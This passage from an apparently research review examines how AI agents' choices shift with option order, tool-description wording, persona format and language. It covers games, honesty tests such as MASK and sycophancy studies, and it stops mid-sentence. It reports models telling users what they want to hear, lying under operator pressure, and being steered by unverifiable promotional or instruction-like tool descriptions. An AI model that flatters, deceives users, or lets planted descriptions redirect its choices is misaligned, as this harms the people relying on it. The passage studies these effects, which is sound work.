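On benchmarks with at least three options, moving all the correct answers from a model's worst letter to its best raised accuracy by 16.7 points on average. PriDe cut this gap to 9.6 points, aggregation (combining each order with its reverse) cut it to 8.2, and using both cut it to 5.3. The two remedies had similar effects on the gap but different effects on the flip rate. PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged and mainly reduced the skew, while aggregation removed about a third of the flips. Aggregation also made some errors more consistent.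 It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

The option letters stayed in their usual order throughout, so these figures combine label and position bias. Customers of commercial models can normally use only aggregation, because prior correction needs the model's probabilities. Didenko and colleagues point out that commercial services rarely provide these.

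Ok and colleagues also asked three recent OpenAI models for one-letter answers to MMLU questions. They measured how often an answer changed between two runs with the options in the same order, and between two runs with the options in different orders. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when the order stayed the same and 1.6% when it differed. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. For these two models, the effect of order on these questions was too small to distinguish from run-to-run variation. GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the order differed (21.0%) than when it stayed the same (16.8%).

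This is reassuring for exams, but it may not extend to choices without a correct answer. Flips among the open models were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. An agent choosing between two equally good suppliers is always in that situation.

### Choosing between equal tools

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested such choices between tools. Agents often find tools in a registry, a directory where each provider writes the description of its own tool. In each trial, a model received two tool listings and a request, such as one for a weather forecast, and had to call exactly one of the tools. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, at temperature 0, and repeated every trial with the listings in the opposite order.

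When the two listings were identical, both models made about 86% of their calls to the tool listed first and 14% to the other, a gap of about 72 percentage points. In an earlier, exploratory round that used neutral listings and covered more models, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 picked the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 21%, a preference for the second tool about as strong as some of the other models' preference for the first.

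For example, suppose a buying agent picks the first of two equal suppliers 86% of the time, and Ash is always listed before Birch. After 50 orders, Ash has 43 and Birch has 7. By the beta formula, the chance that Ash gets the next order is 44/52, or about 85%, and an onlooker would probably say that the agent is loyal to Ash. If somebody then reverses the list, Ash's chance drops to 14%.

Running the agent in both orders gives two useful numbers:

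average share for Ash = (0.86 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.50

order gap = 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72

The average shows that the agent has no preference between the suppliers, but not how it chooses. An agent that tosses a coin also has an average of 0.50, and so does one that always takes the supplier listed second. The order gap distinguishes them, since it is 0 for the agent that tosses a coin and −1 for the one that takes the second supplier. The average is the right prediction of the next choice only if the next list is equally likely to come in either order. If the order is known, the prediction requires the gap as well.

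The same problem arises when experimenters measure persuasion in money. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed shopping agents two products matched on price, rating and specifications. They added a sales sentence to one product and raised its price until the agents chose it only half the time. They took the extra price as the sentence's value to the agent. They put the promoted product first in half of the trials, but warn that a bias towards the first option then averages out to 50% and looks like indifference. An agent that always took the first product would choose the promoted one half the time at any price. The experimenters would then estimate the sentence's value as zero, even though the agent had ignored both the sentence and the price.

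It is therefore better to report provider bias and position bias separately, as Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) did in *BiasBusters*. They collected ten groups of five online services that do the same job, such as translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once. Provider bias is the share of choices that would have to change for each provider to get a fifth of them. Position bias is the same measure for positions in the list. An agent that always chose one provider would score 0.8 for provider bias and 0 for position bias, and an agent that always chose the first service would score the reverse.

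| Model | Provider bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |

Position usually mattered less in groups where one provider dominated. Shuffling the list before each request would spread the position effect evenly over the providers, but would not change the provider bias. The strongest predictor of that bias was how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request. A buyer who rephrases a request could therefore change which provider the agent prefers, even if the list is shuffled.

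### What can outweigh order

Order has the most influence when the options differ little in other ways. In Wang's experiments, GPT-5.4-nano's order gap was 72 points with identical listings and 47 with equivalent listings that were worded differently. Different wording did not reduce the gap for mini, which was 78 points. When one tool did not cover the region or language that the task needed, nano's gap fell to 0, and neither nano nor mini ever picked the unsuitable tool, wherever it was listed.

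Praise could also outweigh order. Wang wrote four kinds of sales phrase with no checkable content, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Adding all four raised a tool's share of calls by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. Against a plain rival, a praised tool listed second got 98% of nano's calls, while a plain tool listed first got 76%. With mini, the two advantages had about the same effect, at 82% and 86%. A checkable specification, such as a forecast's resolution, helped no more than a single superlative.

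The models made more mistakes when a tool was unsuitable because its numerical limit was too low. In one task the agent had to handle a 300 MB file, and one tool accepted files up to 5 MB while the other accepted files up to 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool in half of the trials, and in 80% when its listing included the praise. Across four tasks of this type, praise raised nano's wrong picks from 16% to 51%. Mini's rose from 0% to 21% on the two tasks it was given.

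Nano's order preference also reversed in these trials. It favoured the second place by 71 points when the praise was on the tool that could not do the job, whereas it had favoured the first place by 72 points with a different pair of listings. A correction based on that other pair would have made the prediction for this one worse. Putting the limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised nano's correct picks from 49% to 88% and reduced its preference for the second place from 71 points to 20.

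### Added claims and mere rewording

Adding praise to a tool's description changes its meaning. "World-class" is a claim, however empty, and a reader who believes it has a reason to choose the tool. This matters for interpreting *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that editing a tool's description could raise its use more than tenfold. The researchers gave models two copies of the same tool, one with an edited description. They ran each of 258 requests with the copies in both orders and counted how often the model used each copy correctly. The table gives the edited copy's rate divided by the original's, so 1 means no advantage.

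| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds claims or other content** | | |
| Several additions together | 12.19 | 11.22 |
| Most effective tool, to be used whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Actively maintained | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Over 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| **Rewords the original** | | |
| Longer version | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Casual tone | 1.09 | 0.95 |
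| Shorter version | 1.02 | 0.93 |

The tenfold effect came from a description that combined several claims with a longer text and an example of use. The strongest single addition was partly an instruction, since it told the model to call the tool whenever possible. These results show that models act on statements they can't check. They aren't evidence of sensitivity to wording alone. Edits that only reworded the description had much smaller effects. The largest of these came from the longer version with GPT-4.1, and a longer text may well contain new information.

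Averaging over both orders makes it hard to tell whether tone affects tool choice. When the two descriptions were identical, Qwen2.5-7B used the first copy correctly for 76.7% of requests and the second for none, so each copy would average about 38.4% over both orders. In the test of a professional tone, Qwen used the edited copy correctly for 37.4% of requests and the original for 38.0%. These figures are close to what we would expect if Qwen kept choosing the first tool and ignored the descriptions. The test shows that the change of tone was too weak to overcome Qwen's position bias, but it provides little evidence of how the change would affect an agent without that bias.

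### Products in random order

An experiment with a mock online shop gives a better idea of how much a product's position in the list matters compared with its price or quality. In Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, an agent sees a page with eight products in two rows of four and buys one for a customer who has stated no particular requirements. The researchers ran 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. Each version put the products in a new random order and varied their prices, ratings, review counts and tags. Because these varied independently of the product, a statistical model could estimate the effect of each.

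All three agents tested, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the two middle columns, and Gemini the third and fourth. If all eight products were identical, an agent without position bias would buy each one 12.5% of the time. The estimates for GPT-4.1 imply that it would buy the product in the top left corner about 37% of the time and the one in the bottom right 4% of the time. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top was worth as much to a seller as being able to charge 113% more with Claude, 91% more with GPT-4.1 and 17% more with Gemini.

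Position still mattered when the agents received a plain text list, so page layout did not fully explain the effect. Compared with last place, first place multiplied a product's odds of selection by 7.5 for Claude and 2.9 for GPT-4.1, while Gemini favoured products in third place. Telling the agents to ignore position lowered Claude's factor only slightly, to 7.0, and GPT-4.1's to 2.1. Adding that the customer was price sensitive had a larger effect, lowering Claude's factor to about 3 and GPT-4.1's to about 1. This fits the results with tools, where order mattered less when there was a clear reason to choose an option.

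Other shopping experiments find order effects in the opposite direction. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), 13 of 17 models were sensitive to order when two products had the same price and rating, and most of these favoured the product they saw second. That paper describes order effects in people as typically modest. However, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that when people and models chose songs from randomly ordered lists, people favoured songs near the top far more strongly than most models did. People can show position bias too, and its strength may depend on the task, since they may compare two products carefully but lose patience with a list of songs.

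Allouah and colleagues also used the shop to test rewording in a more natural setting. They had a model rewrite one product's title in each category, with instructions not to invent features. In three quarters of the combinations of category and buying agent, the rewrite made no clear difference. But a new title for a desk pad raised the pad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. The new title moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" forward and called the pad "Large". The increase was 5.3 points with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini, though the Gemini result could be due to chance. The old title already gave the pad's dimensions, so "Large" added little information, but adding it was not quite a pure rewording.

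Any of these preferences can change when a model is updated. During the project, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. With the preview, a product's odds of selection were about 7% better in the bottom row than in the top row. With the official release, they were 80% better in the top row. Some products' shares of purchases also moved by about 25 percentage points, although the products had not changed.

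With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top row's advantage in odds grew from about 41% in early August 2025 to 93% in late September, even without a new version or any change in the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed over those weeks. A trustor that corrected for the bias it had measured in the preview would have corrected in the wrong direction after the upgrade.

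## Games: whether cooperation survives a change of presentation

An agent usually gains nothing by picking a poor tool, but a supplier may well gain by breaking a promise, for example by selling the chairs to a higher bidder. A trustor mainly wants to know whether a trustee will resist that sort of temptation. Researchers study this with games, in which each player's reward depends on what both players choose. They can change how the prompt presents a game while keeping its rules and rewards the same.

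### One persona in three formats

The usual test is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, used these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3 points each | 0 for player 1, 5 for player 2 |
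| **Player 1 defects** | 5 for player 1, 0 for player 2 | 1 point each |

In a single round, a player always earns more points by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 30 points each, while two who always defect earn only 10. Repetition gives a player a reason to cooperate, because defecting now may lead the other player to stop cooperating. That reason disappears in the last round. A strict reasoner who expects defection in round ten has no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and so on back to the first round. The prompts stated that there would be ten rounds, so an agent could justify either cooperating or defecting.

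The experiment, published in October 2026, covered four models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Two copies of the same model played each other, with 30 runs for each version of the prompt. Each copy had a persona, a short text that assigns a model a character and a goal. The persona described a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, and was written as a prose paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The table used the same phrases as the bullets, with a label beside each.

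| Prose | Bullets | Label added in the table |
|---|---|---|
| "maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | Goal |
| "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | Observation focus |
| "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | Strategy |
| "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | Style |

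GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bullets, a fall of 75.2 percentage points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). With the table, it cooperated in about 97% of rounds, although the table's content is almost the same as that of the bullets.

The next table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, for all four models.

| Model | Prose to bullets | Prose to table | Bullets to table |
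|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

Three of these differences could be due to chance: GPT-5.2's 1.2 points, Gemini's 0.3 and DeepSeek's 6.3. Every model cooperated most with prose, but the effect of the table varied. GPT-5.2 cooperated about as much with the table as with prose, while Gemini cooperated about as little with the table as with the bullets. DeepSeek's cooperation changed little between formats. Results from one model would therefore have been a poor basis for predicting how the others behaved.

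*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, a position paper by Ye, Cao and colleagues (May 2026), had already reported a 76-point gap for GPT-5.2 and a gap of only 1 point for another model. It comes from the same team and uses the same game and personas, so it is not an independent replication.

If every round had ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, a fall of 75.2 percentage points in cooperation would have lowered each GPT-5.2 copy's score by about 1.50 points per round. The published averages show a drop of 1.48, so rounds in which only one copy defected must have stayed rare. The wide interval implies that the runs differed a lot, with a standard deviation of roughly 35 percentage points. With the bullets, some pairs probably cooperated for most of the game while most pairs hardly cooperated at all.

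### The description of the game and the layout of its history

Ye and colleagues also kept the prose persona fixed but varied how the prompt described the game. One version used the standard terms. Another used moral language, in which a player could "cooperate fairly" or exploit the other person. A third described the choice in terms of risk.

The effects were smaller. Moral language raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points over the standard terms. The largest difference between any two descriptions was 8.8 points for DeepSeek and 3.3 for Claude. Gemini's largest difference was 9.0 points, which could be due to chance.

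These descriptions keep the payoffs but arguably change the meaning. A reader who learns that defecting means exploiting a person has a reason to reconsider. The paper's own audit card, a checklist for such experiments, treats framing as relevant to a claim about cooperation and persona format as irrelevant. The risk version is also misleading, because it calls cooperation the safer choice when only a cooperator can end a round with nothing.

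A comparison with the persona test suggests that other details of wording also affect cooperation. If moral language added 19.3 points, GPT-5.2's cooperation under the standard description can't have been above 80.7%. In the persona test, with the same prose persona and an equally neutral description, it was 98.2%. The prompts differed in details such as the model's goal, which was to maximise total points under the standard description and to choose a reasonable action in light of the history in the persona test. Such differences seem to have changed cooperation by at least 17 points, nearly as much as the moral language did.

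The last test showed each player the history of earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics such as each player's cooperation rate. Only GPT-5.2 showed a clear effect, cooperating 6.2 points less with sentences than with a table when neither included statistics. The largest differences for Claude (2.7 points) and DeepSeek (1.0) were small and could be chance. Gemini's largest difference, 13.8 points, could also be chance, but it is too large to support the conclusion that layout makes no difference.

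### Copies and fixed opponents

A model's reaction to a new format may depend on its opponent. To test this, Ye and colleagues also ran each model against four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, and one chooses at random. The fourth, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the model's previous move. They compared the two situations with this measure:

amplification = effect between copies − average effect against the four programs

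The effect of format is the absolute difference in cooperation between two formats. Absolute values keep opposite effects from cancelling out, but they also mean that chance differences can only raise the average. A positive result means that playing against a copy increased this effect. Results in the table are in percentage points, and small mismatches come from rounding.

| Model | Formats | Against programs | Between copies | Amplification |
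|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Prose and bullets | 27.1 | 75.2 | +48.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Prose and table | 58.9 | 1.2 | −57.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prose and bullets | 31.5 | 77.7 | +46.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prose and table | 42.9 | 14.3 | −28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prose and bullets | 7.0 | 35.7 | +28.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prose and table | 7.4 | 36.0 | +28.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prose and bullets | 10.1 | 1.3 | −8.7 |
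| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prose and table | 5.5 | 7.7 | +2.2 |

All of these amplification figures are statistically clear except DeepSeek's +2.2.

A made-up example shows how a small change in a player's behaviour can have a larger effect when it plays against a copy of itself. Suppose a player defects unprovoked in 1% of rounds, and defects for the rest of the game once its opponent has defected. A change of format then raises the rate of unprovoked defection to 10%. Against the program that always cooperates, the player's cooperation falls by 9 points, from 99% to 90%. Against a copy of itself, average cooperation over ten rounds falls by about 46 points, from about 91% to 45%, because the first defection by either player soon ends cooperation for both.

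Having a player play against a copy of itself can also hide a difference between formats. Suppose a player always cooperates under one format and plays tit-for-tat under another. Two copies cooperate in every round under either format, because neither defects first. Against the program that always defects, the player cooperates in 100% of rounds under the first format and 10% under the second. Averaged over all four programs, the gap is about 34 percentage points.

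Something like this may explain why GPT-5.2 seemed so stable when the persona changed from prose to a table. But the tit-for-tat explanation alone can't account for the real gap of 58.9 points. No single gap can exceed 100 points, so an average of 58.9 requires differences against at least three of the four programs. GPT-5.2's cooperation must therefore also have changed against tit-for-tat, the program that always cooperates, or both.

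Anyone relying on tests against simple programs would have wrongly expected the table to be a riskier change for GPT-5.2 than the bullets. When copies of the model played each other, the table made almost no difference, while the bullets ended most of the cooperation.

However, the prompt changed along with the opponent. When the model played against a program, the prompt described the opponent as following an unknown fixed policy. In games between copies, it described the other player as a model with the same prompt framing. A player with this information could infer that the other will probably choose as it does, which is a reason to cooperate. The amplification figures therefore combine the effect of the back-and-forth of play with the effect of this extra information.

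### Other explanations for GPT-5.2's drop

The prose and the bullets differ in a few words as well as in format. The prose makes staying competitive a condition on another instruction, while the bullets make it a separate instruction, which might read as slightly more aggressive. But the table contains the same phrase as the bullets, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost fully when given the table. If wording explains the 74-point difference, the cause must be the table's labels, perhaps because "Style" presents competitiveness as a manner of playing and "Goal" puts the long-term payoff first. Even so, that would be a very small change of text for such a large difference.

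Unreadable answers could also have lowered the cooperation rate. Each player had to reply in a fixed data format, and if the software could not read a valid action after one retry, it recorded a defection, which the other player would see in the history and might retaliate against. A persona that made replies harder to read would therefore seem to make the model less cooperative. Unreadable answers probably don't account for most of the drop, though. Even with the unforgiving players of the made-up example, more than one answer in five would have to be unreadable after the retry to bring cooperation down to 23%, and the reply needed only an action and a short reason. A count of unreadable answers for each format would show whether they do.

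A bigger limit on applying these results to trust is that both players always had the same version of the persona. In a market, the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent would usually have different operators, so a change to one persona would not affect the other. The 75 points measure the effect of changing both at once. The 27-point average against the programs is closer to the effect of changing one side, but a buyer is not much like a program that chooses at random.

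The persona also included conflicting instructions to seek a long-term payoff, which favours cooperation, and to exploit the opponent, which favours defection. Models choosing between tools were most sensitive to order when the options were nearly equal, and these instructions may have made cooperation and defection nearly equal for GPT-5.2. A supplier with a plain instruction to keep its promises might be much steadier, but the experiment doesn't test that.

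Finally, the persona is part of the operator's standing instructions, so a supplier's operator could change it from a paragraph to a list without the buyer knowing that its trust score was based on behaviour under the earlier prompt.

### Shuffled options and visible payoffs

The repeated games used one bare set of rules. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, the newest from late 2025, on 1,535 short stories about risks from AI, each built on one of six games. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Two copies of a model each choose once, without communicating.

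In 180 of the stories, the players only need to pick the same option to succeed, which random choices would achieve half the time. With numerical payoffs added to the stories, the models succeeded 85% of the time on average. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, the success rate fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points. The success rates of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by only 3 to 6 points.

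Part of this loss does not reflect badly on the models, because taking the first item is a sensible convention when two people must match without talking and both see the same list. It stops working when their lists may be in different orders. If a model relied entirely on this convention in some stories, giving each copy its own random order would reduce its success on those stories from 100% to 50%. A loss of 10.5 points would therefore correspond to about 21% of the stories. In the rest, the models must have found some other reason to agree, such as one option standing out in the story.

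The smallest losses may also be run-to-run variation. When the researchers repeated the stories without added payoffs five times, the standard deviation of the success rate on a sample of 50 of these coordination problems was 4 points for GPT-5.2 and 5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On all 180 problems it would be roughly half that, so a 3-point loss would still be hard to tell from chance.

Showing the payoffs as numbers, by itself, made models less cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, a related game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The share of choices that were best for the two players together fell by an average of 10.6 points across 14 models. The drop was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast became more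 cooperative. For comparison, a model's overall score had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points across repeated runs of the same prompts.

The numbers could be seen as restating the stories, which already described which outcomes were better for whom, but a reader also learns from them that somebody has set up a game and is keeping score. A person might well play differently on learning that. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. With the stories and no numbers, they cooperated in 47%. Removing a story about weapons changes more than the format, because it also removes the people the weapons might kill.

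### The same game in another language

Translation changes nearly every word but is meant to keep the meaning. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) compares English and Vietnamese prompts for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all released in 2024. The research group is different from the one that designed FIRE.

One test was a public goods game with three players and ten rounds. In each round, a player either puts 10 points into a shared pool or keeps them. The game multiplies the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divides it equally among the players, whether or not they contributed. Since the multiplier is always below three, a player gets back less than 10 points from its own contribution, but the players' combined score is highest when they all contribute.

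When the personas told the players to be cooperative, contributions were up to 29 percentage points more common in English than in Vietnamese. GPT-4o had the largest gap, and Mistral Large had almost none. When the personas told them to be selfish, all three models contributed in about 2% of rounds or fewer in either language, which left little room for the language to reduce cooperation further.

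The Prisoner's Dilemma results are harder to use because the paper contradicts itself about their direction. The main text associates Vietnamese with more defection, but the appendix reports the most defection in English and the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese. The paper also describes the game inconsistently. It labels option A as defection, which fits the printed numbers if they are penalties, but the text treats them as rewards, which would make option A cooperation. Such a mix-up could reverse a conclusion, although nothing in the paper establishes that it did.

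A model may also play differently in Vietnamese because it understands the prompt less well. Huynh and colleagues suspect this of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seemed to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them in one Vietnamese condition with very small payoffs. That would be a failure of comprehension rather than a sign that the model is less cooperative in Vietnamese, but it would still harm a trustor who deals with the model in that language.

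### Rewriting the game as a story

Some evidence suggests that cooperation can survive a thorough rewrite of the prompt. In early 2025, for *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, decided how many to contribute, and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not.

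The original prompt presented the game as an economics experiment. The rewritten prompt called it a community project, referred to contributions as investments, and renamed the two groups "Accountable" and "Independent", but kept the rules the same. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.71 tokens with the original prompt and 18.79 with the new one. It never free-rode, which the paper defines as contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

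Llama's giving was remarkably stable, but the test had little room to find an increase because Llama was already giving almost everything it had. The rewrite also probably encouraged giving. It mentioned community throughout, and players choosing a group were asked to think of the best approach for themselves and potentially for the community's success. A rewrite that made contributing sound foolish would have been a harder test.

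OpenAI's o1-mini had more room to change, and its free-riding fell from 69.3% of decisions to 45.7%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues still count this as a robust result, since o1-mini remained far less generous than Llama. That is a fair reading for someone choosing between the two models, but a drop of a third is large for someone trying to predict what o1-mini will do.

Both results are tentative, because the rewritten prompt was run only once and the original five times. The seven players also react to one another, so their 105 decisions in one run are far from independent. In other single runs, o1-mini's free-riding rose to 90.5% when the researchers raised the multiplier, which makes contributing more rewarding, and was 76.2% when they lowered it. Incentives alone should not produce that pattern, so chance probably played a large part in it, and may have done so in the effect of the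 rewrite too.

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, report much larger effects from weaker evidence. They read cooperation rates off the charts of a 2024 study by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari instead of running models themselves. In that study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 played the same games under different stories, such as two chief executives meeting on business or two friends trying to reach a compromise.

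In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 trials when the story was about business and in about 296 when it was about friends. LLaMA-2's count rose from about 10 to 274, and GPT-3.5's from 26 to 97. Across four games, the friendship story raised cooperation by an average of about 44 percentage points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reduce every effect by 30%, which lowers this average to 31 points. They chose the 30% as a safety margin, not as an estimate of the error in reading the charts.

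Errors in reading the charts are very unlikely to explain a difference between 0 and 296, so there is little doubt that the change is real. It is less clear how much of it reflects prompt sensitivity, since friendship is itself a reason to cooperate. The models are also much older than those in Ye and colleagues' experiment, where the text of the persona hardly changed.

In the reconstructed rates, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, the two models that reacted most strongly to the story, reacted more when the players' incentives conflicted. In Prisoner's Delight, a game in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does, GPT-4 cooperated in all 300 trials with either story. The friendly story raised LLaMA-2's cooperation rate by 14 points in that game, compared with 88 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It raised GPT-3.5's rate by about 24 points in both games.

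## Tests of honesty, opinions and values under rewording

A game tests one kind of choice, but a trustor often wants to know something more general about a trustee, such as whether it tells the truth when a lie would suit its operator. Psychologists call a lasting tendency of this sort a disposition. A model's honesty with one buyer is good evidence of how it will treat the next only if that honesty is a disposition.

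Most tests of dispositions have no correct answers. Experimenters cannot mark a model wrong for saying that university should be free, so they can only check whether it gives the same answer when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Honesty is a partial exception, because they can compare what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise.

MASK is an honesty test with over 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it as first establishing what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), the score is the share of pressured prompts that the model still answers truthfully, so a model that sincerely repeats a false belief counts as honest. In one of MASK's six categories, the standing instructions give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user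 something different. A supplier agent would be in much the same position if its instructions mentioned a shortage of chairs and suggested keeping buyers optimistic.

### Why the original prompt needs repeating

As with the brittleness scores, an experimenter who runs each wording only once can mistake run-to-run variation for an effect of wording. A repeated baseline avoids this: the experimenter runs the original prompt many times and measures how often its answers disagree. Only disagreement beyond that baseline is evidence of prompt sensitivity. For example, if the supplier agent admits the shortage in 80% of runs, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

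The baseline rate at which answers change when a question is simply repeated differs a lot between models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers to identical moral questions collected days or weeks apart. The answers matched 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 97.5% for a Claude Haiku model, but only 85.6% for a model called Luna. If 14% of Luna's answers changed after a paraphrase, that would be no more than repetition alone produces.

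### Many variations of a few prompts

In 2026, a team on ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested 14 models for honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The honesty prompts came from MASK. GPT-4o-mini varied the prompts in 26 ways, including typos, formatting, tone and framing. The team ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation 4 times, and other models scored the replies.

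The team expected more capable models to be less affected, and deeper changes such as tone to matter more than typos. The data supported neither hypothesis. In almost every model, rewording a prompt changed sycophancy scores more than rerunning the same prompt did. The same was true of most models on the other two tests, though less clearly. But a variation that made one model behave worse on one test often had no effect, or the opposite effect, on other models or tests.

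The one exception was that presenting a request as hypothetical consistently made models more sycophantic. The effect was stronger in less capable models, though that trend depends largely on a few weak Llama models. The effect was also picked from 78 comparisons (26 variations on three tests), about four of which would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A hypothetical frame arguably changes the meaning of the request too, since a reader may reasonably be less strict about a plan that nobody will carry out.

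The experiment could only have detected large effects, so the lack of a pattern is weak evidence that none exists. It took five days and used two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy. The honesty and persuasion replies got yes-or-no scores. If a model lies half the time, the average of four such scores has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and pooling two base prompts only reduces this to about 18. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1 from the start, which left little room for change in one direction. The sycophancy scores were on a continuous scale, which may partly explain why an effect showed up there.

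Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested only sycophancy, using thousands of situations and nine open models. They kept each situation the same but added a line in which the user sounded confident, asked for reassurance or expressed distress. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models more sycophantic, but an instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so. These lines add information about the user, so they are not paraphrases. The sensitivity score compares single responses, so a model that flattered users at random half the time would get a score of 0.5, close to the maximum of 0.57, even if it ignored the added lines.

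### Opinions under paraphrase

In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) used a language model to help write 200 opinion questions and to paraphrase each one five times. Five models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". All five are now old, and the newest dates from 2025.

The study measures consistency as the share of answers that match the majority answer to the same question. It was about 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, 90% to 91% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. A question still scores 80% when one of its five answers differs from the other four, so an average of 91% means that between 15% and 45% of the questions got more than one answer.

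Alhetelah and Ahmad also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model that said "Yes" to a random 90% of questions would agree with itself 82% of the time by chance, and its kappa would be about 0. Claude had the highest kappa (0.67), followed by Gemini and DeepSeek (both 0.64). Llama and GPT-3.5 had only 0.31. The paper treats this as a sign of greater sensitivity to phrasing, but these two models may have scored low because they gave one answer to nearly everything. Their answers matched on 92.9% of the prompts, which suggests that they did. Chance agreement would then be so high that a few changed answers would be enough to bring kappa down.

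The researchers ran each prompt only once, so some of the changes may be run-to-run variation, even at temperature 0. Some paraphrases also changed the question. For example, the researchers approved a version of "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?" that asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". A person could think free university is fair and still oppose it because of the cost.

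### Differences between models and differences between wordings

A buyer comparing two suppliers needs to know whether a difference in their answers is a difference between the suppliers or an accident of the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put this question to 12 models in a study published in August 2026. (This is a different Ahmad.) They used ten questions from international surveys of values, such as how important God is in the respondent's life, and calculated three standard deviations for each question:

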